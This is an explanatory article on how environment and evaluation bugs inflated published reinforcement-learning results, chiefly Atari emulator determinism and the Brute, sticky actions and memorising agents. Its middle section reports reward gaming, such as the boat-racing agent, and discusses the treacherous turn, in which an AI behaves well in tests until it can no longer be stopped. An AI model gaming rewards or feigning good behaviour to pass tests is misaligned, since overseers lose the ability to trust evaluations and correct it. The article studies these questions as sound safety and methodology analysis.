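# Environment bugs that silently inflated published reinforcement-learning results

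## What is an environment bug, and how can it raise a published score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to train video-game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems and write code. Most of the training and testing happens inside other software, so a published score is usually the output of a program that may contain mistakes. Some of these mistakes raised published scores and went unnoticed until someone repeated or audited the work. This also matters for AI safety, where one argument relies on the claim that people will reliably discover AI systems' exploits while the systems are still weak.

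### A pole on a cart

The usual beginner's example is CartPole. *Basic Usage*, the introductory guide to the widely used training library Gymnasium, works through it line by line. The task is to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The environment is everything outside the agent. Here, it is the software that takes in each push, calculates where the cart and pole go next, and returns an observation and a reward. The observation is four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is tipping), and the reward is +1 for every step the pole stays up. An episode is one run, which ends when the pole tips too far or after 500 steps.

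The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, so an episode in which the pole stays up for 120 steps has a return of 120, and a perfect episode has a return of 500. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A closed-loop policy chooses each push based on what the agent observes, such as pushing left when the pole leans left. An open-loop policy follows a fixed list of pushes regardless of what the pole does.

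CartPole becomes a benchmark once many researchers test their methods on it. The word means a point of reference, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts it, and a return of 430 means little without one. Researchers supply the comparison by running standard algorithms on the same environment; these are the baselines. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe such comparisons as the common way to justify a new algorithm. The headline of a paper is thus often a difference:

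reported gain = score of the new method − score of the baseline

Whether a score is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, separate two reasons for running an agent in a simulator: to solve that particular simulator, or to use it as a stand-in for learning in the outside world. One of their examples is Go-Explore, an algorithm that got high scores on Atari games partly by resetting the game to chosen states, which an agent controlling a physical machine cannot do. Some researchers called this cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that it would not have been cheating if the paper had stated that its goal was to beat the simulator.

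### Where the flaws sit

Theorists describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the odds of starting in each state, the rule that assigns rewards, and the rule that determines what happens next. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that researchers define their algorithms on this process but test them on software, and seldom spell out how the two correspond. An environment bug, in the broad sense, is a feature of the software that makes the score a worse measure of the task than readers would assume. This includes code that does something its programmer never intended, as well as defaults that work as designed and were reasonable for human players but are wrong for learning agents.

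The clearest cases of an unsuitable default come from emulators, which are programs that reproduce old game consoles. Much of the field's early progress came from agents playing Atari 2600 games through an emulator called Stella. As Castro notes, the console is deterministic by design, so the same joystick moves from the same start always produce the same game. Professional designers made those games for people to enjoy, and determinism hardly matters to a person, who can't repeat thousands of moves with identical timing. A program can, so a game meant to test skill may end up testing memory even though the emulator is working correctly.

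Simulators introduce their own artifacts because their code only approximates how bodies, vehicles or networks behave. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists common errors in simulations of drones and communication networks: movement updates run twice in one step, queues keep their contents when a new episode starts, and throughput is calculated from the traffic users offered instead of the traffic that arrived. An agent will often adapt to such errors without any sign of trouble. *Marathon Environments* (2019), which presents a set of movement tasks built in a video-game engine, reports that the agent learned to solve the buggy version.

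The third place to look is evaluation code, the scripts that run a trained agent and compute its published score. It can be wrong even when the environment is flawless. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a fault in version 1.3 of Gymnasium. Under one of the library's settings for restarting several environments side by side, the logging code dropped the first reward of every episode except each environment's first. In a test where every episode was worth exactly 15, each affected episode was logged as 14. A perfect CartPole episode would be logged as 499 instead of 500. Other errors concern what counts as success. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports 22 bugs in seven benchmarks for robot-control models that follow written instructions. In one, the success check for a shoe-placing task required the toe to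 point a particular way, although the instruction didn't ask for that.

Flaws like these are common in current work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during the training run, even though the environments had been audited before it started. In one public coding environment, the correct solution was readable in the project's version history.

### Three routes to a higher score

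A flaw can raise the reported result in three ways, illustrated here with invented CartPole examples. The first is an exploit, in which the agent learns to gain score through the flaw instead of by doing the task. Suppose the physics code mishandles contact, so that a pole leaning against the end of the track hangs there instead of falling. An agent that learns to drive to the end and stop will score as if it had learned to balance the pole.

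- With the faulty contact code, the policy earns a return of 500.
- With the contact code repaired, the same policy earns 60.

In the second route, the scoring arithmetic is wrong regardless of what the agent does. For example, the evaluation script might not reset its running total to zero between episodes.

- Three episodes with true returns of 100, 100 and 100 average 100.
- The script records 100, 200 and 300, and the paper reports 200.

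Gou and Lu saw this pattern when they ran one of their own counters without the explicit resets it relies on. Episodes worth 15 each were recorded as 15, 30 and 45. They also deliberately created a more drastic case in Pendulum, a standard control task where the best possible return is 0 and all others are negative. When they replaced every reward with zero before it reached the training program, the log showed a perfect score, but the trained policies earned between −1,196 and −1,639 in a test without the fault. The same fault in CartPole would also have shown 0, which is the worst possible score in that task. Whether an arithmetic error raises or lowers an agent's reported score can depend simply on the sign of the rewards.

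The remaining route leaves the new method's score alone and lowers the baseline, so that the gain looks larger.

- Both methods run properly: 450 against 440, a gain of 10.
- A flaw handicaps the baseline: 450 against 250, a gain of 200.

A bug can distort a comparison by affecting only some of the agents. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, found such a bug in their own benchmark, which compares methods of assigning electric cars to charging stations. For two neural-network agents, the code rescaled a distance twice, which shrank the reward's penalty for detours, applied when charging was complete, to about a ten-thousandth of its intended size. A simpler agent kept the full penalty. Moumni and colleagues did not isolate the effect on the final comparison, so this example only illustrates the mechanism. Baseline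 errors did distort published claims in reinforcement learning for language models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers in that field and found that most had understated how well the models performed before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one when the untrained model was measured correctly.

A baseline can also be weak because it was poorly tuned, even when the environment has no bug. Castro recalls that one paper reported beating Rainbow, an established Atari algorithm, but other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. Subtracting a poorly tuned baseline's score overstates the new method's improvement, just as it would if a bug had lowered that score.

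These routes undermine different claims. If faulty arithmetic doubles every method's score, the ranking is still correct, but statements about absolute performance ("the agent solves the task") no longer hold. If the baseline was handicapped, the new method's score of 450 is valid, but the claim of progress is not supported. With an exploit, the claims affected depend on whether the baseline used it too.

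Flaws can also lower scores. Engineers at OpenAI noticed their agent playing the underwater game Seaquest badly, checked the processed images it was receiving, and found that a miscalibrated conversion to greyscale had made the fish vanish into the background. Other flaws make results incomparable. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and Castro reports that losing one ends the episode by default in two popular software libraries but not in two others, with a large effect on measured performance. Moumni and colleagues had a counter that recorded a car as turned away again at every one-second step it spent without a charging station. In one setting it averaged 9,402 rejections per episode when only 75 cars had set out. Across four agents, the average overcount was roughly a hundredfold in Rabat and about tenfold in Tangier, so even comparing the two cities was meaningless. Later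 sections treat inflated, lowered and incomparable results separately.

### What makes a flaw silent

Programmers call a fault silent when it raises no error or warning, and Gou and Lu use the word in that sense. For published results, the definition should be stricter. It should require that the flaw affected a published result, that the authors did not report it, and that an audit later showed how it changed the result. The audit can be a replication, a deliberate disturbance of the environment, a comparison with a simpler method, or a reading of the code. A case that meets all three conditions is silent inflation if the flaw made the result higher or more impressive than it deserved to be.

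The last test excludes some real flaws, because a flaw can leave a conclusion unchanged. In the charging benchmark, random station breakdowns drew on the same stream of random numbers as the agents' random choices, so agents that were supposed to face identical conditions faced different breakdowns. Moumni and colleagues compared 28 matched pairs of runs, with the fault and without it, and found no pair with the same sequence of breakdowns during training. Yet correcting the fault did not detectably change the outcome of an earlier comparison between two reward designs. With only seven random seeds per setting, this is weak evidence that the fault was harmless, but it does not demonstrate inflation either. The test also excludes any flaw that nobody has looked for, so a list of known cases cannot be used to estimate how common silent inflation is.

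The best-known exploit in the field fails the second test. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the course. The agent's developers noticed the behaviour and published it as a warning.

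## Why would anyone expect such exploits to show themselves early?

The boat-racing agent was easy to catch because anyone watching could see the boat going in circles. Some researchers expect people to reliably notice AI systems' exploits and misread goals in much the same way, while the systems are still too weak to do serious harm. If this early-detection claim is true, developers can find dangerous flaws by trial and error. If not, a system can pass its tests with a flaw that matters only once the system becomes more capable.

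### Two versions of the claim

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, base their version of the argument on how organisations adopt technology. They are answering a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes the goal literally and seizes the world's resources to do it. They reply that nobody would give a system that much power until it had performed reliably in less critical settings, where a system that read commands over-literally would fail. For example, an over-literal robot asked to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this process "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

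They acknowledge that reinforcement learning aimed at a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing agents that game their scores, and they mention the boat race as one of many amusing examples. They expect agents designed this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations. But this only protects anyone if the cheating looks like poor performance to whoever is judging it. The boat looked incompetent on screen, but anyone judging it by its score would have thought it was doing very well.

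The same essay describes a flaw that internal validation did not catch. Epic, which makes hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so during validation the tool had information that depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why safety-critical fields are slow to adopt complex models. They expect auditing methods to get much better at catching such errors but say that "we are not there yet".

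The argument from Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, relies more on gradual progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah expected AI systems to have smaller failures before any that cause human extinction. Researchers would then learn from the smaller failures instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. Shah gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. This is better evidence that people notice problems than that they fix them. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

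Shah still held this view in December 2025, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we will see many of the problems in advance". But he added that AI systems will at some point go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and a system that knew where that point was could behave well until it got there. Safety methods therefore have to keep working across a change that nobody can fully test in advance. In the highlights published by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Shah also says that ability grows fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but small changes in the later stages of training can have a large effect on how inclined a model is to misbehave. Good behaviour in one model is therefore weaker evidence about the next than the steady trend in ability would suggest.

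Narayanan and Kapoor's version is stronger than Shah's. They write that any over-literal system would fail the earlier tests, so a single clear exception would count against their claim. Shah writes "many", so only a pattern of exceptions would be a problem.

### What a clean test record is worth

The legal scholar John Danaher framed the idea as an argument about testing, which he called the "safety test objection". According to this objection, if developers rigorously test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, the testing should ensure that it poses no threat to human survival. *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, quotes the objection under that name. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) explains that developers would run the system through many trials in a simulation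 of real situations and, if it seemed benevolent throughout, infer that it was benevolent.

This inference depends on early detection. Passing a test is good evidence of safety only if unsafe systems usually fail it, as Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds of a flaw after a clean record = odds of a flaw before testing × P(clean record if flawed) / P(clean record if sound)

Suppose that half of all systems have a dangerous flaw and that sound systems always pass testing (these numbers are invented). If one flawed system in ten also passes, a system that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being flawed. If nine in ten pass, the chance is 47 per cent, and the developers have learned almost nothing from the testing.

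The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently intelligent AI with harmful goals would deliberately pass tests, behaving well until people had released it and could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Arbital uses a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that alignment is difficult, to show why good behavior is then weak evidence. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't help you tell whether they are honest, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the odds barely change.

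Danaher considers two readings of Bostrom's idea. On the first, it leads to absurdity, because if good behaviour is such weak evidence of safety, a self-driving car may already be hiding dangerous abilities, and engineers would have to give up a kind of inference that has served them well. On the second, the possibility of hidden dangers is real, and people should be even more worried than Bostrom and stop AI research altogether. Danaher uses this conflict to argue that the debate needs a better standard for deciding which possibilities to take seriously.

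### A different barrel

Early tests can mislead even when the system isn't deceiving anyone. Arbital compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. A weak system's behaviour and a stronger system's behaviour come from different barrels.

Taken alone, this would be an argument against learning anything from experience, as Arbital acknowledges. One barrel can be evidence about a similar one, and nobody seriously doubts that an electron will have the same mass next year. The argument needs a specific reason to think the barrels differ. Arbital's main reason, apart from deception, is that a stronger system chooses from a wider range of options.

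The article illustrates this with a fable about an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and finds that tickling works too, so the programmers rule out tickling. Later still, it works out that heroin would produce far more smiles, because the programmers had not changed the goal that made tickling attractive.

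Arbital also gives a semi-formal version. Let U be the quantity the system maximises and V the value of the outcome to people, with V = 0 if nobody runs the system at all. Leaving out the terms for uncertainty, the problem arises when both of these hold:

- Among the few policies available early on, the one with the highest U has V above 0.
- Among the many policies available later, the one with the highest U has V below 0.

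A wider choice of policies also makes it more likely that U greatly overstates V for the one selected, since searching for the highest U tends to pick out such errors.

Whether an exploit shows up early depends on the particular flaw, and general reasoning about weak and strong systems can't settle it. In the invented CartPole example from the previous section, a pole leaning against the end of the track never falls. An agent that drops the pole within a few steps never reaches the end, so it can raise its return only by balancing for longer, and its results show no sign of the flaw. A better agent reaches the end, stays there and collects a return of 500. But if driving to the end is easier to learn than balancing, even a poor agent will find the exploit, and the flaw will show up early.

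### Do small problems have to come first?

One participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, an online discussion of AI safety, argued that less catastrophic failures would come before the worst ones and have the same underlying cause, so people would notice, understand and fix it. Another saw no reason to expect smaller problems to arise first and point to the larger ones. This participant expected very capable systems to have different kinds of problems, particularly once a system could understand its own training and goals. They said an argument that every problem of very capable systems first appears, in a survivable form, in moderately capable ones would change their view.

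*Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if abilities grow gradually, there will be systems in between, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. That is a good reason to expect clumsy deception before skilled deception, but a weaker reason to expect an early warning of every flaw, because an agent can improve gradually while the reward from a bug arrives all at once. In the CartPole example, getting halfway to the end of the track earns no extra reward. Another participant in the 2019 thread remarked that tests can be expected to fail occasionally even without a sudden jump in ability, and suspected that the real disagreement was over how bad a single failure would be.

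*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a middle position from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. On this view, early detection can be useful even if it misses some flaws, and the question is how many it catches.

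*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that AI systems are tested before they are given access to consequential decisions. It argues that people have already given AI such access, with the US armed forces as the main example, and that companies racing one another have an incentive to tolerate errors. The military example is weaker than it looks, because those systems may have been tested beforehand. The point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Arbital compares the situation to generating random programs and keeping only those that sort a list correctly. If no program passes, somebody eventually lowers the standard.

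### Four premises

For an exploit to come to light early and do no further damage, four things must happen:

1. Weak agents find the flaw.
2. Exploiting it leaves a visible sign.
3. Someone looks at the sign.
4. Someone corrects the flaw, and the correction lasts.

The early-detection claim holds only if all four steps happen, so it can fail even if each step is likely. If each step happened nine times in ten once the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

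A case shows that weak agents can miss a flaw only if stronger agents benefited from the flaw and weaker agents in the same software did not. This rules out flaws that no agent used. It also rules out errors in scoring arithmetic, which involve no exploit, though these can still show whether people check their results and fix the problems they find.

A counterexample to the claim that exploits produce visible signs has to show that the exploit looked like real skill in the records researchers normally keep. The choice of record matters because a return of 500 looks the same whether the agent balanced the pole perfectly or left it hanging at the end of the track. A few seconds of video would expose the difference. If nobody made or watched the video, the sign was available and researchers failed to look for it.

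Cases where people didn't look should be the easiest to document. The sign must have been available in public code, logs or replays while other researchers kept relying on the result. The time between publication and audit then gives a rough measure of the failure. People may also look and misunderstand what they see. The programmers in Arbital's fable might see the first odd way of producing smiles and think it's cute. AI Impacts asked Shah about failures that nobody recognises as failures. Shah thought it would be strange for people not to investigate a system that was deliberately hiding information, but had no particular argument that this couldn't happen.

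Evidence of whether a correction lasts comes from what happens after someone reports the flaw. Later papers may keep using the faulty version or comparing new methods with the old, inflated scores. Agents may also find a way around the repair, as in the fable. That would be more serious than slow adoption of the fix, because the underlying problem would still be there. In the 2019 thread, the participant who expected people to fix problems said a likely point of disagreement was whether they would fix the cause or only apply a "bandaid".

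### How far benchmarks can test the claim

Reinforcement-learning benchmarks are a fair place to test these premises because flaws there should be relatively easy to detect. The agent pursues a single number inside software that researchers can often read, rerun and alter, and rival groups have a motive to check one another's results. If a flaw stays hidden for years under these conditions, it can do so without any cunning by the agent. The cases also resemble the game agents that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss.

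An inflated Atari score injures nobody, so nobody has much reason to pay for an audit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces and regulation to make companies more careful where errors have serious consequences, and a neglected game benchmark is weak evidence for or against this. The Epic case is closer to the situation they describe, and internal validation missed the flaw there.

The claim that such exploits show themselves early also depends on what "early" means. Every known benchmark flaw came to light eventually, and most of the agents involved were far too weak to endanger anyone, so a defender of the claim could count every case as a success, however long it took. A more useful test is whether people found the flaw before others relied on the result. Even by that test, the history of agents that play games or steer simulated robots offers no evidence about systems that behave well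 in order to pass, because those agents have no model of the people grading them.

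## How did a deterministic Atari emulator reward memorised moves?

Hundreds of papers have tested agents on Atari games through the same software, which for years let a program score well without looking at the screen. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced it as a platform for evaluating general AI that connects an agent to hundreds of games running in the Stella emulator. One program was meant to do well on many games without special knowledge of any of them, so readers took a high score as evidence that the agent could see what was happening and respond to it.

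### The same game every time

The Atari console and its emulator are deterministic. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the Arcade Learning Environment made play even more repeatable. Resetting a game can leave different values in its timers and memory, so the software includes code that removes these differences and ensures the game always starts from the same state.

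*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how game programmers varied play on a deterministic console. Some games contained a formula that generated a fixed series of random-looking numbers, and they moved one place along the series every frame, even during the title screen. Because people take slightly different amounts of time to start playing, each playthrough began at a different place in the series. Other games used the player's own moves as a source of variation. Neither method varies play when a program starts on the same frame and repeats the same moves every time.

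### The Brute

Some of the researchers behind the Arcade Learning Environment wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this property. It builds a tree in which each node stands for one complete history, meaning every move and every screen since the start of the game. It works as follows:

1. Play an episode and add it to the tree as a path, with the rewards collected along the way.
2. Go back along the path from the end to the start, updating the best total known to follow each move.
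3. In the next episode, follow the best path found so far, but occasionally make a random move.
4. If the random move leads to a higher total, follow the new path from then on.

Leaving out the discount that the full version applies to later rewards, the update in the second step is:

value of move a after history h = reward for a + value of the best known move after that

The Brute values untried moves at minus infinity, so it chooses them only at random. Suppose it plays left, fire, left in a three-move game and scores 10. The value of opening with left is then 10. If it next plays left, right, fire and scores 30, that value rises to 30. One trial is enough because the same three moves will always score 30. The Brute also makes fewer random moves at nodes it has visited often, so it mostly extends a good opening instead of trying alternatives.

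The Brute's tree includes the screens, but in a deterministic game each sequence of moves can lead to only one screen, so a list of the moves contains the same information. The Brute's policy is therefore open-loop in practice.

In a 2015 extended abstract with the same title as the original paper, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues reported that this crude method, the Brute, had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues used a different protocol, in which agents played for 50 million frames and were scored on their average over the last 100 training episodes. Under this protocol, the Brute beat both learning methods in the comparison on two of five games. It did worst on Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. This is probably because random moves seldom get the chicken across, and the Brute has nothing to replay until they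 do.

Under the distinction that Vandergrift and colleagues draw, the Brute is a legitimate way to solve a simulator. Its scores are misleading only as evidence of general ability, which the benchmark was meant to measure. A video would not reveal that the moves are memorised, because in a replayed game of Space Invaders the gun still dodges and fires at the right moments. Finding out whether the player is reacting to anything requires disturbing the game.

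### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small disturbance, which they called sticky actions. At every frame, the software sometimes ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action:

- With probability 1 − ς, the emulator executes the action the agent has just chosen.
- With probability ς, it executes the previous action again.

They set ς to 0.25. If the agent keeps asking for a new action, the action starts immediately 75 per cent of the time and one frame late about 19 per cent of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds, so an agent that watches the screen can usually adjust.

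For a memorised sequence the delays add up. If each of 100 moves differs from the one before, the chance that all of them run exactly as planned is:

0.75¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³, or about one in three trillion

In the experiments by Machado and colleagues, each choice lasted five frames, so 100 choices cover only about eight seconds of play. A sequence that repeats moves is more likely to play out as memorised, because when the next move is the same as the last, it makes no difference whether the software carries out the new choice or repeats the previous action. A sequence of 100 choices with only 20 changes has a chance of 0.75²⁰, or about one in 315, of playing out exactly. The Brute looks up its next move by the complete history, so a late move that changes a single screen may leave it with nothing stored, even if the delay itself doesn't ruin the game.

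Machado and colleagues trained three agents with and without sticky actions: the Brute, DQN (Deep Q-Network) and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST. DQN is the neural-network agent that made Atari a famous benchmark in 2015. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST estimates the value of each move as a weighted sum of hand-designed image features. The table gives average scores, first for the deterministic version and then with sticky actions.

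| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score on Asterix and 90 per cent on Space Invaders, the two games it had been winning. DQN lost at most 11 per cent, and scored slightly higher on two games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair as a comparison, although Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score on both Asterix and Space Invaders. The experiment can't show whether Sarsa(λ) had been relying on repetition or found the games harder with sticky actions.

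All three agents trained under the same conditions in which they were scored, so the Brute's collapse shows that it couldn't learn by memorising moves once the game varied. This is a stronger result than showing that a previously memorised sequence no longer worked.

DQN seems to have made little use of memorisation, although the emulator would have rewarded it. Machado and colleagues also ran DQN with sticky actions on 60 games and compared the scores with earlier published ones. They saw lower scores for DQN and Sarsa(λ) only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

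### Published results that relied on memory

Other agents did rely on the emulator's determinism. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved neural networks to play 61 games, over 150 generations of 100 networks each. Every network played one episode, and the paper reported the score of the best network in the last generation. The games were deterministic, so a second episode would have gone exactly like the first, and no network had to cope with variation.

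*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* included a test for memorisation in which some networks received random static instead of the game screen. The static carried no information about the game, but it was the same in every episode, so a network could use it as a clock and learn which move to make at each moment. These networks scored far better than random play and about as well as the Sarsa(λ) agents that Bellemare and colleagues had published.

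Hausknecht and colleagues compared methods by z-score, the number of standard deviations a method scored above the average on a game. One of their algorithms, NEAT, averaged 0.67 when given the positions of objects on the screen and 0.09 when given static. The difference was statistically significant, so those networks were using their input. HyperNEAT, the only algorithm that could handle raw screen pixels, averaged −0.46 with pixels and −0.78 with static. That difference was not significant, so there was no firm evidence that screen input helped the most general version of the method.

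In the 2015 reanalysis, Hausknecht and Stone took an agent from the earlier work and named it memorizing-NEAT. Machado and colleagues, who reprint the results, describe it as a HyperNEAT agent. Hausknecht and Stone compared it with a second agent, randomized-NEAT, which had evolved on the same games while the software replaced one action in 200 with a random one. They then disturbed the games in three ways:

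- Waiting for a random time of up to 499 frames before play changed memorizing-NEAT's score on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. It also hurt randomized-NEAT considerably.
- Replacing actions with random ones drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores, even at a rate of one in 200.
- Repeating the last action at random did just as much damage to memorizing-NEAT and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

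The third disturbance is essentially what Machado and colleagues later standardised as sticky actions. Without any disturbance, randomized-NEAT was the weaker of the two agents, so the original benchmark ranked the more brittle agent higher. Hausknecht and Stone plotted combined z-scores, which show that the published method depended on memorisation but not how many points memorisation added in any particular game.

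This case is at best a borderline example of silent inflation. The flaw raised a published result, and a later audit showed how. But the original paper stated that the games were deterministic and reported the test with static, so a careful reader in 2014 could have seen most of the problem. Two of the paper's four authors also carried out the audit.

A more dramatic example comes from Ms. Pac-Man. In a 2018 blog post, Alex Irpan recalled Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 project whose publicity announced a score of 1 million points against a human high score of 266,330. Whenever the agent completed a level, it saved its moves and replayed them each time it reached that level again. Without this trick it scored about 25,000, so determinism raised the score roughly fortyfold, from far below the human record to far above it. Irpan took both figures from the project's own plots, so the inflation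 was not silent either, though the headline gave the larger one.

### Why random starts did not close the hole

The developers of DQN had already tried to discourage memorisation. When they evaluated the agent, they used "no-op starts", making it do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it began to play. Another DeepMind group used "human starts", beginning each game from a position chosen at random from a person's recorded play.

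Both methods vary only the start of the game. After that, the emulator is as deterministic as before, and Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well. Allowing up to 30 no-ops gives 31 possible starts, so a program trained on all of them needs to memorise at most 31 games. The long random waits that Hausknecht and Stone used were more revealing partly because memorizing-NEAT had not been trained with them. A disturbance that exposes memorisation in an existing agent may not prevent it in the next one if developers train that agent on the same limited set of starts.

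In some games, such as Freeway, the wait makes no difference, according to Machado and colleagues. Results in *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) suggest how little a no-op start can test in Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes. The researchers trained agents with evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a network and moves towards the copies that score best. They then played each of 12 saved Q\*bert policies 30 times with no-op starts, and nine of the policies got exactly the same score every time. This doesn't prove that those nine had memorised the game, since a policy that reacts to the screen could also repeat itself. But 30 evaluations gave no more information about their scores than one would have.

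Another problem with human starts is that scores from different starting positions aren't comparable. In Pong, an agent can earn up to 21 points from a full game, but fewer if it takes over late.

Adding random actions throughout the game stops memorisation, but it can also hurt good players. In Q\*bert, a player loses a life if one wrong hop takes it off the pyramid. Sticky actions do less harm because they only repeat the agent's own previous action, which the agent can plan for. If it stops pushing the joystick shortly before it lands near an edge, the old action will probably have ended by the time it lands.

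Q\*bert also contains a bug that rewards precise timing. One policy trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, because it sometimes triggered the bug. The next best policy averaged 16,673. The same network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, which differed only in their random starts. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported the bug as a finding, so it did not silently inflate their results. In 2017, Machado and colleagues had already mentioned that a perfectly timed sequence of actions could exploit bugs in Q\*bert, and their footnote credits a personal communication from the researcher Ziyu Wang. The footnote doesn't describe the bug, so it may not be the same one.

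The difference between random starts and sticky actions led to a public dispute in 2018, when Uber AI Labs announced that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents rarely find any reward. Uber reported 2 million points with game-specific information and 35,000 without it. Irpan objected that Uber had tested the agent only with no-op starts, while the earlier record it claimed to beat was set with sticky actions. Irpan was more concerned about training. Go-Explore first finds good sequences of moves by using resets, or by replaying stored moves as the Brute does, and only then trains a network to follow them under varying conditions. A sequence that works only because nothing varies might be impossible to make reliable. Irpan compared this to an archer who learns to hit a tiny bullseye in still air and must then hit it in a strong wind.

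This worry turned out to be unfounded for Montezuma's Revenge. In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues trained and tested the final networks with sticky actions. The networks averaged 43,791 points without game-specific information (the previous best was 11,618) and 1,731,645 with it. The method had changed since 2018, so these are not corrected versions of the original scores, but they show that the main result did not depend on the easier test. The test mattered more in Pitfall, another difficult game, where some earlier agents had scored points but none had done so with sticky actions.

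### Faults that distorted scores in other ways

Besides being deterministic, the Arcade Learning Environment had ordinary bugs, several of which lowered scores or made them impossible to compare. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found these bugs while training agents on 61 games.

In Asterix the score counter returns to zero at one million, and the emulator reports this as a reward of minus one million. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's score climb towards a million and then collapse to seemingly random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. They saw the same pattern in the published Asterix scores of two leading agents, Rainbow and Ape-X. A weaker agent that stopped just short of a million could therefore rank above a stronger one that had passed it. Video Pinball and Defender have the same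 fault. The researchers suggest ignoring very large negative rewards, because no genuine reward in the 61 games was below −1,000.

Two other games can get stuck and never end. This happened regularly in BattleZone and less often in Yar's Revenge. Once a game was stuck, even 20 hours of random moves earned no reward and didn't end it. One such episode can ruin a whole training run. Toromanoff and colleagues found the bug by chance when they removed the usual time limit, which had kept everyone else from seeing it. They expect that other games may have it too. They dealt with it by ending any episode in which an agent goes five minutes without a reward.

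The time limit on each episode can also distort scores. Machado and colleagues stopped each episode after five minutes of game time, while most later papers allowed 30. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the agent never dies and its score grows steadily, so the longer limit gives about six times as many points for the same play. When several agents all survive to the limit, the differences between their scores mean very little. In Montezuma's Revenge, a limit of 400,000 frames held scores down. Without it, one Go-Explore agent frequently passed 40 million points in the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

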